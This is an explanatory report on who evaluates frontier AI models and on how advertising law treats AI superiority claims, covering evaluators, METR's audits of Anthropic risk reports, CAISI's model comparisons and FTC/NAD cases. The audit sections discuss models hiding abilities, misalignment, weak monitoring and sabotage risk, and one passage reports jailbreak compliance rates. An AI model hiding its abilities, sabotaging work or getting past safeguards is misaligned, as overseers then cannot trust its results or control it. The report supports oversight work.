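| Evaluator | What it tests | Access to models | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | General ability, coding, cyber defense, cost | Models on sale, some of them before launch | Private company |
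| Vals AI | Finance, law, software and other paid work | Models on sale | Private company |
| Epoch AI | Mathematics, science, long coding projects | Mostly models on sale | Nonprofit; OpenAI commissioned problems for its FrontierMath test |
| METR | What AI agents can do and the risks they pose | Models on sale, plus private information from some developers | Nonprofit that takes donations |
| University researchers | Bias, health advice, hacking and much else | Mostly models that anyone can use | Universities and research grants |
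| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST | Hacking, software, science, mathematics, safeguards | Open-weight models on its own servers; US models, some with safeguards off | US government |
| UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Hacking, among other risks | Similar to CAISI's in their joint tests | UK government |
| European Commission, through its AI Office | General-purpose models covered by the AI Act | Legal power to evaluate them | EU budget |

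The Commission gained its powers only in August 2026. The others publish results, though not always on their own terms.

Universities also build tests that other evaluators run. Both CAISI and UK AISI, for example, use ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University created. But outsiders with ordinary access can't inspect a developer's training data. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compared 186 reports that developers published at release with 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from outsiders. The study covers social effects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact, not capability. Outsiders examined bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously than developers did, but only developers could say with authority where their training data came from. This also limits outside checks of capability claims made at launch, because a university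 can't search the training data for a test's answers.

### What "independent" can mean

Vals AI advertises "Independent Evaluation, Unbiased Benchmarks", and Artificial Analysis also calls its work independent. The word can refer to four things:

- Money: whether the evaluator's income depends on the companies it tests. Arena, for example, sells evaluations to developers it ranks.
- Choice of test: whether the evaluator decides what to measure, or a developer does.
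- Access: whether the evaluator can test the model without the developer's permission.
- Publication: whether the developer can edit or stop the results.

An evaluator may be independent in some of these ways and not in others. For example, a university laboratory may pay its own staff and write its own test, but borrow an unreleased model from a developer that must approve the paper before it is published. Even if the laboratory's work is honest, what gets published can mislead the public. If five such laboratories test a model that is exactly as good as its rival, and each has an even chance of finding it ahead, there is a 97% chance that at least one will, and the developer can block every paper that doesn't favour its model.

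### Benchmarks made with partners

On November 10, 2026, Artificial Analysis announced a partnership with Google DeepMind to launch DeepMind's Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark, which tests agents on office-style work with complex visual files. Artificial Analysis also ranks Google's Gemini models against other companies' models. An outside evaluator can run every model under the same conditions, but that does not make the choice of test independent.

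Google DeepMind could gain from this without cheating, because its researchers may write tasks about problems they have already been working on, and so have already trained Gemini to handle. But a leading laboratory may also know better than most outsiders what current models do poorly. Before relying on a Gemini lead on the new test, a reader could check whether Gemini also does well on similar tests, such as GDP.pdf, the long-document test that a Meta model led in October.

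IBM and NVIDIA advise on the scope and methods of the cyber defense index that Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in September. Collinear AI and Vercel each contributed a private test, and researchers at Berkeley contributed a third test. IBM and NVIDIA also make AI models, and an engineer at Vercel praised Claude Fable 5.2 in Anthropic's launch announcement. These ties give buyers a reason to ask whether any company with a model in the ranking has seen the private tasks, though they don't show that the index favors anyone.

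Vals AI has a similar arrangement for its ranking of web search tools, with four search companies, Exa, Keenable, Parallel and Tavily, as partners. It tests each tool with the same model and harness, on private legal and financial tasks written by experts. These precautions matter more than usual because the partners sell the kind of product being ranked.

### What an audit examines

Auditors of an AI company judge whether the company's evidence supports what it says about itself, whereas a benchmark run produces a score.

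Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows what an auditor has to work with. Its section on misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) is a chain of numbered claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Another is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and several more concern how likely Anthropic is to prevent harm if something goes wrong. An auditor has to check the evidence for each claim and decide whether the conclusion still follows if one is weak.

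Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk of catastrophe from its models as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which a benchmark could not have shown.

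Auditors can use benchmark results as part of their evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it used its own estimate of the model's time horizon alongside nonpublic material from Anthropic. A high score supports a developer's claim at launch, but in an audit it can be a reason for concern, because a more capable model could do more damage.

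METR has also criticized an argument without showing that its conclusion was false. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this. Anthropic returned to the subject in August. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

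METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The pilot assessed the danger from misaligned AI agents that these companies use internally.

These audits cover safety and risk, so a customer could not use even a perfect result to judge whether Claude writes better code or gives better medical advice than GPT.

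### What Anthropic lets METR see and say

Anthropic gave METR very different terms for three pieces of work in the fall of 2026:

| Work | What METR could see | Anthropic's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| October review (misalignment) | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could veto the review or redact any part |
| November review (automated research) | A private version of the risk report and extensive other nonpublic data | Could redact nonpublic information, but METR could disclose that it had |
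| Team inside Anthropic, announced October 15 | Internal tools and systems, almost on a par with Anthropic's own risk team | No veto over METR's risk analysis |

Anthropic redacted nothing in the October review. METR changed some wording and improved one of its methods after comments from Anthropic, but kept all of its conclusions. Anthropic's willingness to let such a critical review appear is reassuring. But a veto can influence a review even if it is never used, because the reviewer may soften a draft to avoid it.

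The third arrangement removes that problem. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and access to Anthropic's systems.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed such teams in September and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers that METR has too few staff, lacks real independence, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts people from AI laboratories. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from auditing Anthropic under the rules for accountants.

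METR's record is a partial answer. It said publicly that the case Anthropic made in its February report was inadequate, and it was at least as blunt in October. An organization that only wanted to please Anthropic is unlikely to have done this. The point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic grants METR its access, whereas bank supervisors get theirs from the law, so a bank can't remove them when it dislikes their findings.

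### Audit rules in Europe and the United States

The European Commission has had legal authority to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the EU market since August 2, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, August 2026). It can also fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

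To decide whether a model poses systemic risk under the AI Act, a regulator needs to know whether it is capable enough to be dangerous. Most launch claims are about small differences between a model and its closest rival, which the regulator does not need to know for this decision.

*What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, November 2026) describes the voluntary commitments that companies in the United States have made under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI.) *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, on January 31, 2027, so the first auditors may start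 work before they know what standard to apply. The companies will also hire their own auditors, so the auditors will not be financially independent unless the standards address this.

NIST has also drafted guidance for measuring "uplift", or how much AI adds to what people can do, and is accepting comments on it until February 22, 2027. Uplift matters for safety if the person is trying to build a weapon. The same methods could help test productivity claims, because they measure what people achieve with a model instead of what the model scores alone.

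### CAISI's comparisons of Chinese models

None of these audits or rules leads to a certificate that one model is better than another. CAISI's comparisons of Chinese and American models are the closest thing to an official capability ranking.

CAISI's first large comparison, in September 2025, covered three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every test. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. When evaluators used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

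CAISI (2026) tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. DeepSeek's own results made V4 look about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. These are CAISI's scores, in percent:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
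| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, semi-private set) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| Average of three mathematics tests | 98 | 94 | 96 |

On the six public tests of software, science and mathematics, V4's average is slightly higher than that of Opus 4.6. On PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, whose questions are not public, V4 trails by 16 and 17 points. Contamination would produce this pattern, but V4 also trails by 14 points on the public hacking challenges, so difficulty probably explains part of it. Most scores on the science and mathematics tests are so high that those tests can hardly separate strong models.

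CAISI combines the results with a method from educational testing called item response theory. Each model i has an ability θ and each task j has a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

This is essentially Arena's formula with a task in place of the rival model. CAISI's software finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then converts the abilities to an Elo-like scale, on which GPT-5.5 scored 1260, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 scored 800, each with a margin of error just under 30 points. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead means that its odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4's, so on a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

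The design has several strengths. CAISI committed to the set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop any that DeepSeek did well on. It ran V4 with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and first reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to check that the model was working properly. Because the weights are public, CAISI could do all this without DeepSeek's permission. The ranking is still far from general, since it includes no tests of writing or health care. It also relies partly on SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI had abandoned two months earlier because of its flaws.

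Access was more limited with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out in July, a few days before the planned release of the model's weights. Moonshot's hosting of K3 limited which tests UK AISI and CAISI could run, and K3's overall hacking score came from a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

They also had K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, but the network had no defenders.

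### A government check of a launch claim

CAISI checked a developer's claim to lead in July 2026. The Chinese company Z.ai had said that its open-weight model GLM-5.2 was "the strongest open-source model" on standard coding benchmarks, with an ability roughly between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives these scores in percent, with standard errors in brackets where available:

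| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | 41.7 (4.5) | 43.8 (5.4) | 60.7 (4.0) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.3 (2.0) | 73.6 (2.8) | 87.1 (1.5) |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3 (2.9) | 32 | 48.4 (3.0) |

CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but it defined coding to include hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored too close together to separate on the two software engineering tests, so GLM-5.2's advantage comes mainly from the hacking challenges, where V4 Pro's score is an estimate from a sample of the tasks.

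Z.ai's comparison of GLM-5.2 with Claude held up less well. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, whose tasks are private, so Z.ai could not have trained on them. This result shows that a customer with new programming tasks should not expect GLM-5.2 to match Opus. It does not disprove Z.ai's claim, which was limited to standard benchmarks and similar token use.

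CAISI tested the American models (Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview) without their system-level safeguards, a form that customers can't buy. This avoided the refusals and fallbacks that had interfered with other evaluators' tests of Claude, and it is the right choice for measuring what a model can do. But on hacking tasks, an ordinary customer may get much less from these models than CAISI did, so the gap that customers experience may be smaller than the one CAISI measured.

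### The interests of a government

CAISI doesn't sell AI models, but it is part of a government that wants American companies to win. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek results, Howard Lutnick, the secretary of commerce, said they showed that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI has since been renamed CAISSI. Its duties, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include helping to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards" and guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. People would not treat a commercial evaluator with that stated purpose as neutral.

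These interests can affect which questions CAISI asks, even if every answer is accurate. All the comparisons described here assess a Chinese model. CAISI (2025) also measured how far models agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points. An American agency could reasonably want to know this, but an agency in another country might choose different political questions.

CAISI's results have not always favored American companies, however, which suggests that promoting American products is not its only aim. In 2025, it found that DeepSeek's best model cost more to use than a comparable American one. But in 2026, it reported that DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model it chose for comparison, on five of seven benchmarks.

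Other governments and researchers can check much of this work by downloading the Chinese models and running them on the public benchmarks with CAISI's settings. They can't check the PortBench results, which are some of the strongest evidence against DeepSeek's and Z.ai's claims, because CAISI hasn't published the tasks. CAISI could let an institute outside the United States run PortBench under a confidentiality agreement, or publish the tasks once it stops using them.

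## What advertising law requires of a superiority claim

A government can also check a launch claim without running the model, by asking the developer what evidence it had. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can do this under a law against unfair and deceptive business practices. Rivals can also challenge a claim in court or before the National Advertising Division (NAD), a body the advertising industry set up in 1971 to judge whether ads are truthful. In each case, the first issue is whether the developer made a factual claim.

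### Puffery or fact

Puffery is praise so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable customer would take it as fact, and an advertiser needs no evidence for it. *Stay ADvised* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm DWT, describes several recent NAD decisions about which claims count as puffery.

Vacation Inc. sells the "World's Best-Smelling Sunscreen". NAD accepted this as puffery on packaging, because customers wouldn't expect the company to have smelled every sunscreen in the world and because taste in scents is subjective. But on Vacation's website, the same words appeared directly above a five-star rating and the number of reviews. Customers could think the claim was based on those reviews, so NAD recommended a change.

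PetIQ called its flea collar "the hardest working collar that money can buy". NAD thought the line might be puffery on its own, but PetIQ had placed it among statements about seasonal protection, which turned it into a claim that the collar worked better than others. PetIQ's evidence was that its collar had the same active ingredients as a leading rival, lasted as long and cost less. NAD found that this evidence supported at most a claim about value.

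The table applies this reasoning to phrases from AI launches. The middle column is a prediction, not a ruling.

| Launch phrase | Probable reading | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "A new standard for professional work" (GPT-6.2) | Puffery, if it stood alone | Names no measure and no rival |
| "The world's most intelligent and aligned model" (GPT-6 Astra) | Uncertain | Intelligence has no agreed measure, but OpenAI published scores with the claim |
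| "The best model for software engineering to date" (GPT-6 Astra) | Factual | Programmers can test and compare models at this work |
| "Best-in-class performance to cost ratio" (Llama 4 Maverick) | Factual | Buyers can measure both performance and cost |
| "State-of-the-art" on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (GPT-6 Astra) | Factual | Names the test |

OpenAI could defend "most intelligent" by arguing that nobody expects a company to have tested every model in the world, and that people disagree about what intelligence is. But OpenAI's benchmark scores, like the stars above the sunscreen reviews, suggest that someone measured intelligence and Astra won, which makes the claim more likely to be read as a statement of fact. OpenAI might then have to say what it measured. When a supplement company called itself the "#1 Beets Brand in America", NAD recommended that it disclose that the ranking was by units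 sold.

Even a vague phrase can be treated as a claim of superiority. SafelyYou, which sells an AI system that detects falls in care homes, advertised "industry-leading capabilities and reliability." BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain SafelyYou Safety AI Claims Supported* (2026) reports that NAD read the phrase as a superiority claim and recommended that the company drop it for lack of reliable comparative evidence.

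A developer would also gain little by presenting a claim as an opinion, as OpenAI did when it said it believes GPT-6.2 Astra is the best model for scientists. In *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), the National Advertising Division (NAD) reviewed an ad for Microsoft's AI assistant that reported that 67%, 70% and 75% of users "say they are more productive" after successively longer periods of use. Microsoft had those results from a survey of 885 users, but NAD found that the precise percentages and time frames made this an objective claim about productivity, which a survey of users' impressions could not support.

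### Evidence before the claim

Under the FTC's policy statement on substantiation (FTC, 1984), an advertiser must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before publishing it. If the ad uses a phrase such as "tests prove", the advertiser must have the tests. The advertiser must also have any support that the ad only implies, so a developer that prints a bar chart under the word "best" should have a comparison as good as the chart suggests.

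Suppose a developer announces on Monday that its model is the best at coding, without having compared it with any rival, and an independent evaluator finds on Friday that it is. The developer still broke the rule, because Friday's result can't replace the evidence it should have had before making the claim. The FTC may, however, consider that result when it decides whether to bring a case or how broad an order to seek.

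NAD also expects companies to support superiority claims with current data, so even a well-supported claim can become outdated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon lost first place on the Vals Index six days after Google cited the ranking. Google could still report the October 6 ranking with its date, but it would need new evidence to keep calling Argon the leader.

When an ad doesn't mention or imply a particular level of support, the FTC weighs six factors to decide how much evidence is enough:

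- the type of claim
- the product
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the benefits if it is true
- the cost of developing the evidence
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable

The last factor is typically the most important, according to guidance from the ANA (2024), a trade association for advertisers. The others can still make a large difference. Someone could die if a company wrongly claims that its model is the best at recognizing a stroke, whereas a customer wastes only a few dollars if the false claim is that it writes the best limericks. The cost of testing is a weaker excuse when a developer has billions of dollars and the missing test is a few hundred blind comparisons.

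Health claims face a stricter standard. The FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* requires competent and reliable scientific evidence for claims about a product's health benefits or safety, and the ANA guidance adds that health claims may need well-controlled studies in people. A developer whose model scored highest on HealthBench could therefore say so, but would probably need a clinical trial to claim that the model improves patients' health.

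The FTC's means of enforcing these rules are less settled. Simpson Thacher's *The Ad Standard* (2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated an order the FTC issued after deciding a false-advertising case in its own administrative process.

### Workado's 98.3%

Workado sold a tool for telling whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, students in Norway built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and Workado took its 98.3% figure from their tests on academic writing.

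Workado promoted the tool mainly for marketing copy and other everyday text. The students had also published their results on non-academic text, where their best accuracy was 74.5% and the model recognized only 53.2% of the AI-written samples.

Workado's advertised figure was poor evidence, even though outside testers produced it, because the test used a different kind of text from what customers would submit. A launch claim can fail in the same way if a developer cites its model's scores on exam questions as proof that the model is good at office work.

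The FTC's announcement carelessly gave the tool's accuracy as 53% and quoted an official who compared it to a coin toss. If the students' test had equal numbers of human and AI texts, and produced both the 53.2% accuracy on AI texts and the 74.5% overall accuracy, the model must have recognized 95.8% of the human texts, compared with 50% for a coin toss. So the tool would rarely have accused an honest student, but it would have missed nearly half of the AI-written essays. The advertised 98.3% was far too high whether the tool's accuracy was 53% or 74.5%.

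The case ended in August 2025 with the FTC's *Decision and Order*, in which Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. For 20 years, Workado may not advertise how well its products detect AI-made content unless it has competent and reliable evidence each time it makes the claim. Each violation could cost it up to $53,088. The company also has to keep detailed records of its tests, including:

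- the protocols, the data and any statistical analysis
- the steps it took to keep test data separate from training data
- its reasons for thinking that the test data suit the product's expected uses

The second item concerns contamination and the third concerns validity. The order binds only Workado, but another AI company could treat the list as a preview of what the FTC might ask for.

Two advocacy groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center, asked the FTC to make Workado submit its tools for independent testing. The FTC declined, replying that evidence can include independent testing but that the order was already adequate. The FTC's summary of the proposed settlement, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), described a duty to post a statement about the evidence on Workado's website, but the final order has no such duty. Workado can therefore comply by running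 its own tests and keeping the results in its files.

### Pieces Technologies and one error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies sells software that summarizes hospital patients' records for doctors and nurses. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company advertised its rates of hallucinations, which are false or misleading statements in a model's output. It claimed a rate below 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations and below one in 100,000, which is the same limit, for "severe" ones.

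Pieces would have needed a huge sample to establish such a low rate. If the rate means one summary in 100,000, then even if reviewers found no severe errors, they would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries to be 95% confident that the true rate was below that limit, because (1 − 0.00001)^300,000 is about 5%. At five minutes per summary, that would take 25,000 hours.

The rate might instead count individual statements. If each summary contained 50 statements, and errors were independent, reviewers could reach the same confidence with 6,000 summaries. But one severe error per 100,000 statements would mean that about one summary in 2,000 had a severe error. A hospital has to know which definition Pieces used before deciding how carefully doctors should check the summaries.

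The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated Pieces under the state's consumer protection law and called the figures "likely inaccurate". At least four major Texas hospitals were using the software. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and told The HIPAA Journal that the industry had no shared system for classifying such errors by risk (*Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*). The errors are hard to measure without one, but that is also a reason for a company to explain its own system whenever it advertises an error rate.

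The two sides filed a settlement in court in late August 2024 that included no fine and did not resolve the true rate. According to Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG's Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024), Pieces must define any accuracy metric it advertises and disclose how it calculated that metric. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* notes that Pieces may use a third-party auditor to substantiate the metric instead. The settlement also bans unsubstantiated claims about accuracy, and its terms run through 2029 (Rangel, 2024, *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*).

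Texas therefore required more openness than the FTC did. Many benchmark results would not meet these terms, since Reuel and colleagues found at least one basic setting missing from 96.5% of the reports they collected.

### How a rival can object

A competitor can sue over a launch claim under the federal Lanham Act. The competitor must prove that the developer made a false or misleading statement of fact that deceived, or tended to deceive, a substantial part of its audience. The remaining requirements, according to the law firm Kilpatrick Stockton, are that the deception was likely to influence purchases, that the statement entered interstate commerce, and that the competitor has lost, or is likely to lose, sales or goodwill.

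A rival that sues has a heavier burden of proof than the FTC. It generally has to show that the claim is false or misleading, not just that the developer had no evidence for it. But if the developer says that tests prove its claim, the rival can win by showing that they don't. A developer that cites benchmarks may therefore be easier to sue than one that only calls its model the best.

The National Advertising Division (NAD) is quicker and cheaper than litigation. It hears complaints from competitors and also opens its own inquiries. Following its recommendations is voluntary, but if a company refuses, NAD can refer the case to the FTC, which makes its own decision. Either side can appeal NAD's decision to a five-member panel, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2024* (2025).

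*NAD Continues To Scrutinize AI Claims* (Mon, 2026) counted four AI inquiries in the 12 months to June. In the fourth, Kami Vision withdrew claims that it had made the first AI fall-detection camera and that the camera was very accurate.

SafelyYou defended its claims more vigorously, with data on more than 143,000 falls in nearly 500 care communities. It still had to change its unqualified claim that its system was "proven to reduce falls, risk, and costs". Kilpatrick's *AI Claims Under the Microscope* explains that SafelyYou's own report acknowledged its data could not show what had caused the improvements. Yet NAD accepted a claim that the system was "proven" to reduce falls by 40% in the communities SafelyYou serves, which Kilpatrick attributes to the narrower wording. The distinction is hard to defend, because limiting a claim to existing customers doesn't show that the product caused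 their results. NAD also accepted "over 99% accuracy", provided the company disclosed that the figure came from a single study.

One NAD inquiry did concern the launch of a leading general-purpose model, Google's Gemini, in December 2023. Advanced Television's *Google unlists Gemini capabilities video* (2024) reports that NAD asked whether a video accurately showed the model's performance. Google unlisted the video but kept it viewable alongside a blog post about how it had made the demonstration. NAD closed the case without reviewing the claims on their merits, according to BBB National Programs, so the inquiry gives little guidance on superiority claims.

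European law regulates comparisons more directly. Under a 2006 EU directive, a company that compares its product with an identifiable rival's must compare them objectively, on features that are material, relevant, verifiable and representative. The UK's advertising code has a similar rule and, like the FTC, requires advertisers to have their evidence before they publish. A launch table that names Claude or Gemini is such a comparison. A developer that picks unusual tests could struggle to show that they are representative, and one that relies on private questions could struggle to show that its results are verifiable.

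### Would a launch table be enough?

The FTC could ask OpenAI for its basis for calling GPT-6 Astra the best model for software engineering, and OpenAI could send its table of coding benchmarks.

OpenAI would have a reasonable case. The FTC declined to demand independent testing even from Workado. In the Copilot decision, NAD wrote that it prefers industry-standard tests, sometimes accepts a company's own, and does not require perfect evidence. Experts usually compare models with benchmarks, and outsiders wrote many of those in launch tables. OpenAI could add that NIST found consistent evaluation practices only beginning to emerge in 2026, so there was no settled standard for it to violate. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) likewise describes the standard of evidence for AI performance claims as still developing.

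The FTC could reply that the evidence has to fit the claim. Astra had the top score in only three of the table's six coding rows, so OpenAI's own evidence would count against its claim, as SafelyYou's did. Experts could testify about faulty benchmarks and small leads, citing OpenAI's audits and Anthropic's advice about leads under 3 points.

Footnotes and system cards would give OpenAI limited protection. NAD requires disclosures to be clear and conspicuous, and in the Copilot case it found that support pages with no link from the ad did not meet this standard. But it excused Microsoft's failure to disclose file-size limits because very few users reached them. Anthropic could make the same argument about Fable 5's fallback to a weaker model, which the company expected in fewer than 5% of sessions. The argument would be much weaker for an ad aimed at biologists, whose questions trigger the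 safeguards far more often.

A self-reported table can probably support a claim about a score on a named test if the developer kept good records and disclosed the important settings. It probably can't support "best model for software engineering" when rivals score higher in half the rows. The case would be harder if one model led every row by a clear margin, and the answer might then depend on how well the tests matched programmers' work.
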